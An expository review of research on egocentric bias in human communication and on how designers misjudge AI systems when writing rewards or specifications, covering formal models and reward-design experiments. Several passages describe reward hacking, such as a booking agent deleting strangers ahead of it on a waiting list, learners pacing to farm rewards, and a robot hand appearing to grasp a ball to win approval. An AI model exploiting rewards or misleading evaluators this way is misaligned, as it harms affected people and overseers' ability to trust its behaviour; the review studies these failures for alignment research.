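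When the speaker could not see the small box, the 16 listeners favoured the duck within a few tenths of a second of hearing "big", too soon to be reacting to the word "duck". When both people could see all four objects, the listeners waited for the word "duck". When an object was hidden from the speaker, the listeners still kept it in mind. After identifying the duck, they looked at the hidden object more often when it was a small box than when it was something unrelated, such as a bar of soap.

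The two sets of results are compatible. In the candle grid, the hidden candle fitted the director's words better than the intended one because it was the smallest, whereas in Heller's displays "big" never described the hidden object. Listeners may keep the speaker's view in mind from the start and still find it hard to ignore an object that matches the description perfectly.

Other critics think the director task exaggerates the problem. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* reports two replications, one with scripted directors and one with directors who chose their own words. It argues that the original scripted instructions were uncooperative because they gave addressees less information than people normally would. If so, addressees made mistakes because they expected the speaker to be helpful.

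The psycholinguist Paula Rubio-Fernández argued in 2017 that the task may measure selective attention instead of reasoning about other minds. An addressee can succeed by ignoring the blocked slots, without thinking about the director, and can fail because of distraction. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* similarly criticizes researchers across the field for treating performance as a sign of social skill without also measuring how much self-control the task demands.

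Removing the director helps test whether attention explains the errors. *Seeing Through Other Eyes* describes a version in which participants see the same shelf with nobody behind it and have to ignore anything on a grey background. Adults have made more errors when following a speaker's view than when following an arbitrary rule, so attention is unlikely to explain everything. Still, the 23% of trials with a wrong reach does not measure egocentrism alone.

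All these experiments concern listeners, but a specifier is in the speaker's position. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, review evidence on speakers. When two people repeatedly describe the same abstract shapes to each other, their descriptions get shorter. If one of them then gets a new partner, the descriptions lengthen again, so speakers keep track of who has heard what. But the descriptions stay shorter than they were at first. Perhaps speakers assume the newcomer shares some of what they worked out with the old partner, or perhaps practice has taught them a more efficient description.

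Heller and Brown-Schmidt propose that people represent their own knowledge and their partner's separately, and compare the two throughout a conversation. In Horton and Keysar's account, by contrast, speakers consult the partner's view only as a check. Recent results are difficult for both accounts to explain. Barr and colleagues changed an object on a screen while the speaker was looking away, so the listener knew that the speaker's picture of the display was out of date. Listeners identified the object early only when both the old display and the new one allowed it. When the two displays allowed identification at different moments, listeners were even slower than when neither allowed an early answer. Keeping two incompatible views in mind seems to take effort in itself.

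### Ambiguity as a division of labour

A speaker who leaves something unclear may be making a reasonable choice. In *Ambiguity, accessibility, and a division of labor for communicative success* (2008), the psychologist Victor Ferreira argued that speakers say what is easy to say and leave listeners, who usually have plenty of context, to work out what it means. This saves effort overall if avoiding every ambiguity is hard for speakers and choosing the right meaning is easy for listeners.

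A simple calculation makes the argument more precise. Let c be the cost of stating a condition, p the chance that the listener gets it wrong if the speaker leaves it out, and L the loss if that happens. Leaving it out is sensible when

c > p × L

Suppose that a developer needs one minute to write "keep a backup" and 20 minutes to repair the damage if an agent fails to keep one. If the agent forgets 2% of the time, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes, so the sentence isn't worth writing. If it forgets 20% of the time, the expected loss is 4 minutes, and she should write it. Egocentric bias can therefore lead her to leave out an instruction while reasonably trying to save effort. If she thinks the agent forgets 2% of the time when it really forgets 20% of the time, she will omit the sentence, which would be sensible if her estimate were right. Worse, backups may never cross her mind,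 in which case she makes no calculation at all.

Keysar and colleagues explained their results partly in terms of effort. Interpreting words from one's own point of view is quick, speakers usually adapt what they say to the listener, and a partner can correct most of the remaining errors. On this view, egocentrism saves effort and works well as long as someone is there to point out misunderstandings.

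Ferrell and Rohde, in *Seeing the moose with binoculars*, tested whether speakers put their own ease first. Eighty participants heard a short story containing ambiguous sentences, such as one about a woman who "saw a moose with binoculars". A cartoon showed them the correct meaning, for example a moose that had binoculars. They then retold the story to someone who had not seen the cartoon. Although nobody had asked them to be clear, they avoided the ambiguity 73.9% of the time. The rate was 80.3% for ambiguous pronouns and 61.7% for sentences like "Every hiker sees a moose", which could be about one moose or several.

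Speakers in this experiment made more effort than we would expect under a strict division of labour. But some may only have been describing the picture, since someone who has just seen a moose holding binoculars is likely to mention them. The remaining 26% could reflect laziness or a failure to notice. Ferrell and Rohde speculate that speakers knew they could clear up any confusion later, but the experiment did not test this.

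Speakers leave out things that a listener can easily infer. Heller and Brown-Schmidt cite experiments in which people retelling events were less likely to mention the tool someone had used if it was the typical one. For example, someone describing how a friend sliced a loaf will probably not mention a bread knife, but they will mention a saw. This is good audience design if the listener knows what people normally use, but it fails when the speaker and listener have different ideas of what is normal.

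### How small the curse of knowledge can be

An influential 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom seemed to show that even adults cannot set aside what they know. In a picture story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container a 34% chance, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved it.

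Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times, with 3,074 participants in all. They found an effect in the same direction but less than half as large, at 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.47. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the largest of the seven experiments, the two figures were 22% and 17%. They concluded that the effect may be too small to matter much in everyday life.

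They also doubted that the task measures egocentrism properly. In two of the experiments, people who knew that the violin was in a purple container also rated the red one higher than uninformed people did, a difference that knowing the violin's location cannot explain.

These results weaken any claim that private knowledge alone badly distorts adults' judgement, but they don't cast doubt on the much larger gaps found in the experiments with speakers. Participants in the violin experiment read plainly that Vicki did not see the move, and, like Keysar and Henly's overhearers, they do not have to convey anything. Perhaps knowing something adds only a few points to the gap, and most of the gap comes from composing a message or from having no reminder of what the other person doesn't know.

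### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that adults can take another person's perspective and usually do, but that their own knowledge sometimes interferes. *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations* similarly says that common ground makes comprehension faster and more accurate, although people occasionally consider information only they have. Ryskin et al. (2014) add that success at perspective-taking depends on working memory and the ability to suppress a response.

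People also don't always use their ability to take another person's perspective. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* gives the example of Prue Leith, a judge on the television contest *The Great British Bake Off*. In 2017 she congratulated the winner on Twitter hours before the final was broadcast in Britain. She understood time zones but had forgotten that she was in a different one.

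Researchers still disagree about when people consider the other person's view, how often their own view overrides it, and how much this matters outside the laboratory.

### Predictions for people who write specifications

None of these experiments involved an AI system, so the predictions below are inferences. The effort-saving explanation, by comparison, assumes that specifiers judge the system roughly correctly and leave out only what is not worth writing.

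If specifiers start from their own view, they should leave out conditions and background more often than the main goal, because they are thinking about the goal and the background feels like part of the situation. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to a defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out, because the answer seems obvious. People trying to save effort would also leave out background, since a listener can often infer it, but they should keep any condition that is hard to guess or harmful to get wrong. The two explanations' predictions therefore differ most for unusual conditions, such as a rule that the company must never move a particular customer's data abroad. An experimenter could give specifiers a fact like this, tell them that the agent doesn't have it, and vary how long they have known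 it. If those who have known it for weeks leave it out more often, familiarity is a more likely cause than saving effort, because the agent needs the fact just as much either way.

Omissions should also increase with expertise, because more things seem obvious to an expert. Hinds's experiments, in which experts misjudged how beginners would perform, are consistent with this. If experts were only saving effort, they would leave out more only when the system shared their expertise. With a system that lacked it, they might even include more than beginners, since naming a condition takes them little effort. But experts also know what can go wrong. An engineer who has once lost a database will probably remember to ask for a backup, so the prediction applies more to routine background than to well-known hazards.

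Omissions should also increase as the system comes to seem more familiar or human, much as speakers overestimated more with friends and spouses than with strangers, and perhaps less with listeners who did not share their language. Epley and colleagues expect people to start from their own view only when it seems relevant. People on opposite sides of a dispute, such as loggers and environmentalists, tend to overestimate how different their opponents are, so specifiers might even explain too much to a system that seems very alien. The evidence from studies of reasoning about false beliefs is less settled. In *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) noted that nobody had fully demonstrated that social distance affects this reasoning, and tested for an effect in three experiments with 1,308 people.

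If users leave things out to save effort, then as they gain experience they should omit more but choose better what to omit, so their overestimation gap should shrink. If familiarity instead makes them treat the system as though it shared their view, they should omit more and the gap should grow. To study the effect of seeming human, researchers could give one model a mechanical and a friendly conversational style while keeping its ability to infer missing details the same. They would need to ask users what they thought each version could do, because a friendly style may also create false beliefs about the machine.

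If egocentric bias causes the gaps in a specification, the specifier's confidence should be a poor guide to where they are. In one of Epley's experiments, the more clearly a background story settled what a message meant, the clearer participants expected the message to be to someone who had not read the story (the correlation across 12 stories was 0.70). This kind of confidence depends on how clear the text is to its writer, and a condition that never came to mind raises no doubt. By contrast, someone who leaves a condition out to save effort knows roughly where the risk lies. Researchers could ask specifiers to mark where the system is most likely to go wrong, then compare the marks with its actual mistakes. If specifiers found their own omissions much more often than chance, that would favour effort-saving as the explanation.

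Finally, telling specifiers about the system's limits should only partly help. A developer who learns that an agent cannot read her team's chat history will probably add a decision made there yesterday, but may forget one from last year that now feels like general knowledge. If she had left both out only to save effort, she would reconsider what was worth writing and include both.

Raising the stakes is a less decisive test, because money also reduced the bias in the taste test, although the tasters knew what the other people lacked. Researchers could pay specifiers for good results without telling them anything new about the system. Specifiers who had been saving effort should then add the conditions that matter most. If they wrote more but still left out the same important conditions, saving effort would be an unlikely explanation.

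## Formal models of a reward designer who misjudges the machine

A designer who leaves out a condition because it seems obvious can write a reward that looks perfect to them but produces behaviour they did not want. Several researchers have modelled this problem mathematically, showing when a false belief about a machine leads to a bad reward and how the machine might infer from the reward what its designer wanted.

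### One task, two models

The formal models describe a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, a starting state, and a discount factor. The discount factor is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) use "domain" to mean everything in a model of a task except the reward. Their framework has two domains because the designer and the machine may model the same task differently. The designer's domain contains her beliefs about what the machine can do and what its actions lead to, while the machine's domain contains what is true.

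The designer also has an expectation set, a list of limits on how often the machine should visit certain states. "Never enter this state" sets the frequency to zero, and "reach this state" requires it to be above zero. Two definitions follow:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the designer thinks the machine might choose would meet all her expectations in her own domain.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the machine's domain breaks at least one expectation.

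The developer's booking agent earns one point for each place it gains on a waiting list. She expects it to gain places and never to remove a stranger. In her domain, the agent cannot cancel other people's bookings, so the best policy is to watch for cancellations. That policy meets both expectations, so her reward is human-sufficient. In the machine's domain, deleting the three people ahead scores highest, so the same reward is misspecified. She had no reason to write a penalty for removing strangers, because in her domain the agent could never incur it.

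*Goal Alignment* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, argued more generally that a user's beliefs about a system skew what the user tells it. But a designer can also go wrong when her model of the domain is accurate. She might know that the machine can cancel other bookings but fail to work out that doing so would earn the most points. The framework allows for this with a separate "planning function", which represents the policies she expects the machine to choose.

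The framework does not explain where a false belief comes from. The developer may have assumed that the agent shares her sense of fair play, which would be egocentric bias, or she may have read outdated documentation. The mathematics is the same in both cases. It shows that a false belief about the agent can produce a misspecified reward, but not that people hold egocentric beliefs.

### The two switches

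In Mechergui and Sreedharan's simplest example, a machine faces two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the machine to reach the safe state but confuses the switches, believing, for example, that the left one is safe when it is actually the right. Rewards attach to actions, and the machine cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can set only two numbers, the reward for pressing left and the reward for pressing right.

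- If left earns more, the machine presses left. She accepts this reward because she expects it to lead to safety, and the machine ends up in the unsafe state.
- If right earns more, the machine presses right and ends up safe. But she would reject this reward, because she believes it leads to the unsafe state.
- If both earn the same, pressing left is still one of the optimal policies, so the reward is misspecified even if she accepts it.

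This proves the paper's Theorem 1, that in some tasks no reward the designer would accept reliably produces the behaviour she wants, even though the machine is capable of it. Writing the reward more carefully would not help the supervisor. Either she must learn how the switches are wired, or the machine must find out what she expected to happen.

The example depends on what she can reward. If she could award a point for being in the safe state, that one reward would work in both domains. This suggests that designers should reward outcomes, not the actions they expect to bring them about. People don't always do this. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that people write both the goal and their intended solution into the reward, and cite as evidence a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues in which experts' rewards sometimes failed to encode the task. Rewarding outcomes also doesn't prevent omissions,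 since "one point per place gained" rewards an outcome and still leaves something out.

### Working back to what the designer expected

If the designer's expectations carry over to the machine's domain but her reward does not, the machine should try to recover her expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm does this for states she wants the machine to reach or avoid. It assumes that the machine knows her domain and that she correctly works out the optimal policies in it.

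1. In the designer's domain, find every state that no optimal policy visits. Any state she wants to rule out must be in this group, or she would not have accepted the reward.
2. Find every state that all optimal policies visit. Any state she wants the machine to reach must be in this group.
3. In the machine's domain, look for a policy that avoids the whole first group and visits the whole second group. If one exists, follow it without asking anything.
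4. If not, find the policy that comes closest and ask the designer about the states where it falls short ("Do I need to avoid this?").
5. Update both groups with her answers and try again.

In the waiting-list case, removing a stranger from the list falls into the first group, because no optimal policy in the developer's domain does it. The agent can avoid this by watching for cancellations, so it would leave strangers alone without needing to ask. But the first group also contains harmless things the developer never thought of, so this caution will also lead to some unnecessary questions.

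The researchers tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, small maps that a simulated robot crosses square by square. It used between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of map. The highest average came from an 11-by-11 grid with a moving walkway that the simulated designer did not know about, and even there the questions covered only a small share of the 121 squares. An older method based on asking users about possible side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

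The experiments had no human participants. The researchers created the designer's false beliefs by altering each task and answered the algorithm's questions from the true list of expectations. A larger simplification was to assume that the machine knew exactly what the designer believed.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax that assumption by giving the machine a set of models the user might hold. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. He doesn't know the city has a metro, so he expects to walk past certain landmarks on the way. He may want to see them, but he doesn't say so because he thinks every route passes them. The researchers call such unavoidable points bottleneck states. Their algorithm finds the bottlenecks in each model the user might hold, then asks him only the questions about them that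 it needs to choose a route.

This is the closest formal counterpart to leaving something out because it seems obvious. On 8-by-8 grids in three of the four environments, the algorithm needed about 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. It relies on people recognising an unstated wish when asked about it, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. That seems plausible, but the researchers had not yet run a user study.

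Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models a similar task. Each model had to name the goals missing from an incomplete list, given the robot's view of a planning problem, a user's mistaken view of it and the plan the user expected. No model asked a question unless instructed to. Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the missing goals, depending on the type of problem, and Gemma-4-26B found between 30% and 49%.

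Asking questions first, with otherwise identical wording, raised Gemma's share in all five types of problem, but raised Qwen's in only one and lowered it in four. The result may not hold for human users, because another language model played the user and sometimes listed the goals outright or gave false information. Gemma and Qwen were also fairly small models, well behind the strongest available. A more important limitation for egocentric bias is that the researchers removed goals at random, whereas people who rely on their own view should tend to leave out goals they take for granted.

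The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) learns a task from a person's demonstrations and estimates which features of the task they leave unclear. It names those features in a message, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A machine can also allow for omissions without asking anything. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that it should treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. A written reward is good evidence only for the situations she had in mind, because those are the ones in which she thought about what it would lead to. Their formula for the probability of a written reward is

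P(written reward | true reward, imagined world) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true reward the machine would get, on average, if it followed the written reward in the world the designer imagined. The number β represents her skill, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The better a written reward would have worked in that world, the more likely she was to write it.

Suppose a designer imagines a garden where a lawn lies between a robot and its target. Going round the lawn costs 1 point in lost time. She could write a reward that sends the robot round or one that sends it across, and she writes the first. The robot has to infer whether she minds it walking on the grass. It starts by giving equal odds to two possibilities, that crossing costs her 3 points and that it costs her nothing. With β = 1:

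- If she minds, going round is worth −1 and crossing −3. The probability that she would write this reward is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 88%.
- If she doesn't mind, going round is worth −1 and crossing 0. The probability is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 27%.

The probability that she minds therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 77%.

Now suppose the real garden contains lava, which she never imagined and which may be harmless or may subtract 10 points. In the garden she had in mind, no reward could have led the robot onto lava, so V is the same in both cases. Her written reward is no evidence either way, and the odds stay at 50:50. Say a shortcut across one square of lava is worth 8 points if lava is harmless and −2 if it isn't, while a detour is worth 5 regardless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare worst cases, so it takes the detour. A robot that took the missing penalty to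 mean lava is harmless would choose the shortcut.

In their simulations, this method reliably kept robots off lava when the robots could tell the types of terrain apart. It also helped when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods performed poorly when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. Another drawback of the method's caution is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

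The simulated designers made random mistakes, and the researchers left systematic ones to future work. Egocentric bias is systematic, so β describes it poorly. But the imagined world in the formula captures part of the bias well, because a designer cannot penalise something that never comes to mind.

### Does Theorem 1 rule this out?

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that it does. Inverse reward design searches for one true reward that holds in both the imagined world and the real one, but in the switch example no reward for pressing a switch holds in both.

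This conclusion seems too strong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach rewards to states, so the true reward could be a point for reaching the safe state. They also define the imagined world as the one in which the designer believes the machine will act, which could include her mistake about the wiring. If the robot knows she thinks the left switch leads to safety, her reward for pressing left is evidence that she wants it to reach the safe state, so it should press right. Theorem 1 is then a serious obstacle only when no reward available to the robot can express the outcome she wants. But this defence, like *Expectation Alignment*, requires the robot to know her false beliefs. The lava simulations tested only unfamiliar terrain, not mistaken beliefs about what actions do.

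Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments don't settle the matter either. In their tests, inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations per problem on average, while their own algorithm cannot break any if its assumptions hold. However, they had replaced the inference step in inverse reward design with a simple rule that rewarded every state the designer might want and penalised every state she might not. Only their own algorithm could ask questions.

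### When the machine misjudges the person

All these methods rely on assumptions about the designer, which can also be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies robots that learn a reward by watching someone act. A literal person just does the task well, whereas a pedagogic person chooses actions to teach the robot. Suppose a robot sees someone walk on the pavement beside some grass, having started with a 50% probability that grass is off limits. A literal person with no objection to walking on grass would choose the pavement half the time, so a robot that expects a literal person should raise the probability to 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 67%. A pedagogic person with no objection would always walk on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that expects teaching becomes certain that grass is off limits. If the person was acting literally, that robot is far too confident.

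Let U(person, robot) be how well a pair does. Milli and Dragan proved that for any task in which the two share the same goal:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because the proof assumes that teaching helps a literal robot, or at least does no harm. Wrongly expecting a teacher is therefore never better than wrongly expecting a literal person, and is usually worse. Egocentric bias could make the middle step fail, because a person may change a message so that it becomes clearer only to themselves.

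The researchers checked the result on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids, some of them while trying to teach a learner which colours of tile were safe. Even from the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward at least as accurately as the pedagogic one. One reason may be that the pedagogic model fit only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. Simulations suggested that this explains only part of the pedagogic robot's shortfall.

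A more accurate model of people's behavior may not help a machine infer what they want, because predicting and inferring are different tasks. Milli and Dragan constructed a case with two possible goals and three possible signals, two of which reveal the goal. One model made the observed signals four times as probable as the other did, yet it was worse at inferring the goals (a likelihood of 0.125 against 0.148). It was better at predicting how often people would give one of the revealing signals, but that signal needed no interpretation. The other model was better at interpreting the ambiguous signal.

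A machine can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a simulated person who demonstrates only routes that end at the goal, since "goal" suggests the end of a journey. She never considers a route that avoids lava but ends elsewhere. The robot assumes she considered that route and rejected it, so it learns a badly wrong reward. Other errors of this kind did no harm on average, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Written specifications carry the same risk, because an omission alone doesn't show whether the writer rejected a condition or never thought of it.

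*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) presents two theorems about how accurate a model of the person has to be. The first shows that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on an imaginary person whose behaviour is distorted at exactly the actions the machine observes. The second shows that if behaviour changes in a more regular way as the reward changes, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the difference between the assumed and real behaviour.

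The researchers also worked out what this means for someone with false beliefs about what actions lead to. If Δ is the largest error in the machine's model of those beliefs, the difference in behaviour is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − discount factor)²

Halving the error halves this limit, but the limit can still be too loose to be useful. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 800 × Δ, and raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases it to 80,000 × Δ.

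Their experimental results were more encouraging than the limit. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft and tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played. The players held a false belief about the machine they were controlling, but it concerned physics rather than what the machine knew.

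Feedback on finished behaviour raises the same problem. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened, in this case a grasp. They prove that this method can recover the evaluator's values if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the cases judged. For example, if the gym's customer always assumed that his agent had left other people's bookings alone, his feedback could not show how much he would mind the agent removing them.

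## Experiments in which people write or give rewards

The formal models show how a false belief about a machine could lead someone to write a bad reward. In experiments people do write bad rewards, including about half of the participants with training in the subject in one study. But most of their mistakes concern how a learning system uses a reward, and hardly any of the experiments gave people a chance to leave something out. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence for egocentric bias than one might infer from their error rates.

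### Experts who scored each situation

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities who had studied or used reinforcement learning (training by reward). Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could for a game called Hungry Thirsty, and the ten who did best would earn a $10 bonus.

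The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for it to be not hungry on as many of the 200 steps as possible. To write a reward, participants filled in four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest correct reward matches the aim by giving 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

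All the available algorithms could learn from that simple reward, but 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate one to guide the agent along the way. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a similar preference in a spacecraft-landing game, where 10 of 11 participants chose frequent rewards over rare ones.

The researchers then worked out the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it achieved the aim. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. A reward had to work in every layout, so 16 of the 30 (53%) failed to encode the task.

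One participant, P25, ranked the agent's four possible states, and the reward followed that ranking: 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever. The agent gets 0.3 on most steps if it stays there. Leaving is risky because the food can be nine steps away, and at that distance the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty. If it does get thirsty on the way, it gets −1 on every step back to the water. Under the simple reward, the agent gets nothing for standing by the water, so it has to go and find food.

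Booth and colleagues trace most of the failures to this way of thinking. In their sessions, 83% of the experts talked about how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that some situations come up more often than others. The experts scored each situation separately, but the algorithm added up the scores over time. P23 noticed the problem and said that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water and collect points. Yet P23's own reward function gave 0.5 for that situation, and it failed when food and water were far apart.

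This could be egocentric bias. A human assistant who heard that hunger alone scored 0.3 would take it to mean "not as bad as being thirsty too", and the experts may have expected the algorithm to do the same. Or they may have known that the algorithm adds up rewards but failed to work out the consequences, which is hard to do in one's head. Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework separates these two errors, but we can't separate them in this experiment. The main results don't include predictions of how well each reward would work, so we can't calculate an overestimation gap from them. The form also had four boxes that everyone had to fill in, so no one could have forgotten a condition.

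### Trial and error as a safeguard

Designers who misjudge a machine can still discover their mistake by watching what it does. Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Participants in the experiment tried an average of 4.1 different rewards.

Trial and error exposes only the mistakes that show up in the trials, though. The notebook picked a layout at random each time a participant trained an agent. Food and water are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 layouts, the hard ones, so someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) of never seeing a hard layout. Eleven participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones, and this may explain some of those failures. If so, those participants erred because of limited experience, much like the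 designer in *Inverse Reward Design* who never imagined lava.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One reward that participant P20 discarded kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per game during training, while the one P20 submitted kept it fed for 0.2 steps with the same algorithm. The 68% probably overstates the problem, because a difference of 4 steps in a 200-step game was enough to count. But the researchers also compared 5,196 rewards by computer and found that a reward's performance at a discount factor of 0.99 barely predicted its performance at 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07). Someone who adjusts a reward until the agent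 behaves well may therefore have learned only that the reward suits that agent, not whether it describes the task.

### A reward cycle

Rewarding each good step can backfire even on a simple task. Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk three steps along a path to the door. She gives it 1 point for each step towards the door and 0 for each step back, and training ends when the dog goes in. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

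- Walking to the door earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.
- Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

A dog that maximises reward will therefore never go in. The owner could fix this by taking away 1 point for each step back, which cuts the value of pacing to 0.53, or by rewarding the dog only at the door. The problem also disappears if the dog cares little about the future: with a discount factor of 0.5, finishing is worth 1.75 and pacing is worth 1.33.

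The owner's rewards make sense as messages, because a dog that understood each point to mean "yes, that way" would go straight to the door. Researchers can therefore test what kind of learner people have in mind by checking whether they create reward cycles.

### Rewards as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) ran this test with virtual dogs that had to reach a house by a path around a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Feedback from 36 of them contained at least one reward cycle.

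These participants believed that the dogs wanted rewards, and still gave them a way to collect rewards without ever going home. When the researchers asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. When a cycle passed through the garden and included punishments, the researchers counted it only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would find it worthwhile.

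Their feedback mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which makes cycles even easier. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found only one person whose feedback would have suited a dog that maximised reward.

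Ho and colleagues then tested whether people would change their approach if they saw it fail. In three further experiments, 540 people trained a virtual dog or child that actually learned from their feedback over ten "game days". Some learners treated feedback as messages about which action was right, and others maximised their total reward. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising learners often paced up and down it without ever reaching the goal. Participants reduced rewards for steps along the path no more for these learners than for the others. A better strategy existed, because in simulations a fixed policy that mainly rewarded reaching the goal and punished walking backwards eventually taught every type of learner.

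Experience made some difference when training went well. In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog whose behavior was scripted. After it had done the task perfectly for seven days, their average feedback around the largest cycle was no longer detectably above zero. They still rewarded the individual steps, but less than before.

The results fit egocentric projection quite well. People seem to expect a learner to try to work out what the teacher wants, as they themselves would. But the strategy could also come from experience with other learners. Parents praise children in this way and it often works, so participants may have been giving feedback suited to a different audience. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one,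 which may be correct when the learner is human. Ignorance could also explain the results, since nobody told participants how the dogs learned, and none of the learners was labelled an AI system.

In one version, the dog was scripted to improve on a set schedule, regardless of participants' feedback. All 37 participants rated their own training above 4 on a 7-point scale. Because the dog did improve, they had good reason to think they were helping, so their ratings are not clear evidence of overconfidence. The question also came after the training and did not ask how the dog had understood them.

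People may adapt better when they know how much a learner will have to do alone. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who gives instructions to a closely supervised learner ("pick that mushroom") but tells a more independent one what is valuable ("green mushrooms tend to be tasty"). The model predicted what people said in an online experiment. If people can make that adjustment in words, much of their trouble with rewards may come from using an unfamiliar medium.

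### The learners people teach best

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, reasoned that people should do best when teaching a learner that resembles the one they imagine. They proved that an ideal teacher, who knows exactly how each learner works, would teach every learner in the family they studied equally fast. Differences in how well people teach different learners should therefore reflect their assumptions.

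The researchers analysed data from 749 people, each of whom trained three virtual dogs. Each dog moved along a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and had 40 steps to learn to head for the door from every tile. The dog started beside the door, and started there again each time it went home, so participants had to drive it away before they could teach it to come back. Half the participants could see how a reward would change the dog's current preferences before they committed to it.

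| Learner | Success with preview | Success without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the future (discount factor 0) | 51% | 47% |
| Discount factor 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Discount factor 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.9) | 22% | 25% |
| Reads messages, adds them up | 30% | 33% |
| Reads messages, averages them | 27% | 26% |

People were about twice as successful with a dog that ignored the future as with a far-sighted one. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that experts judge each situation separately and neglect the running total of rewards.

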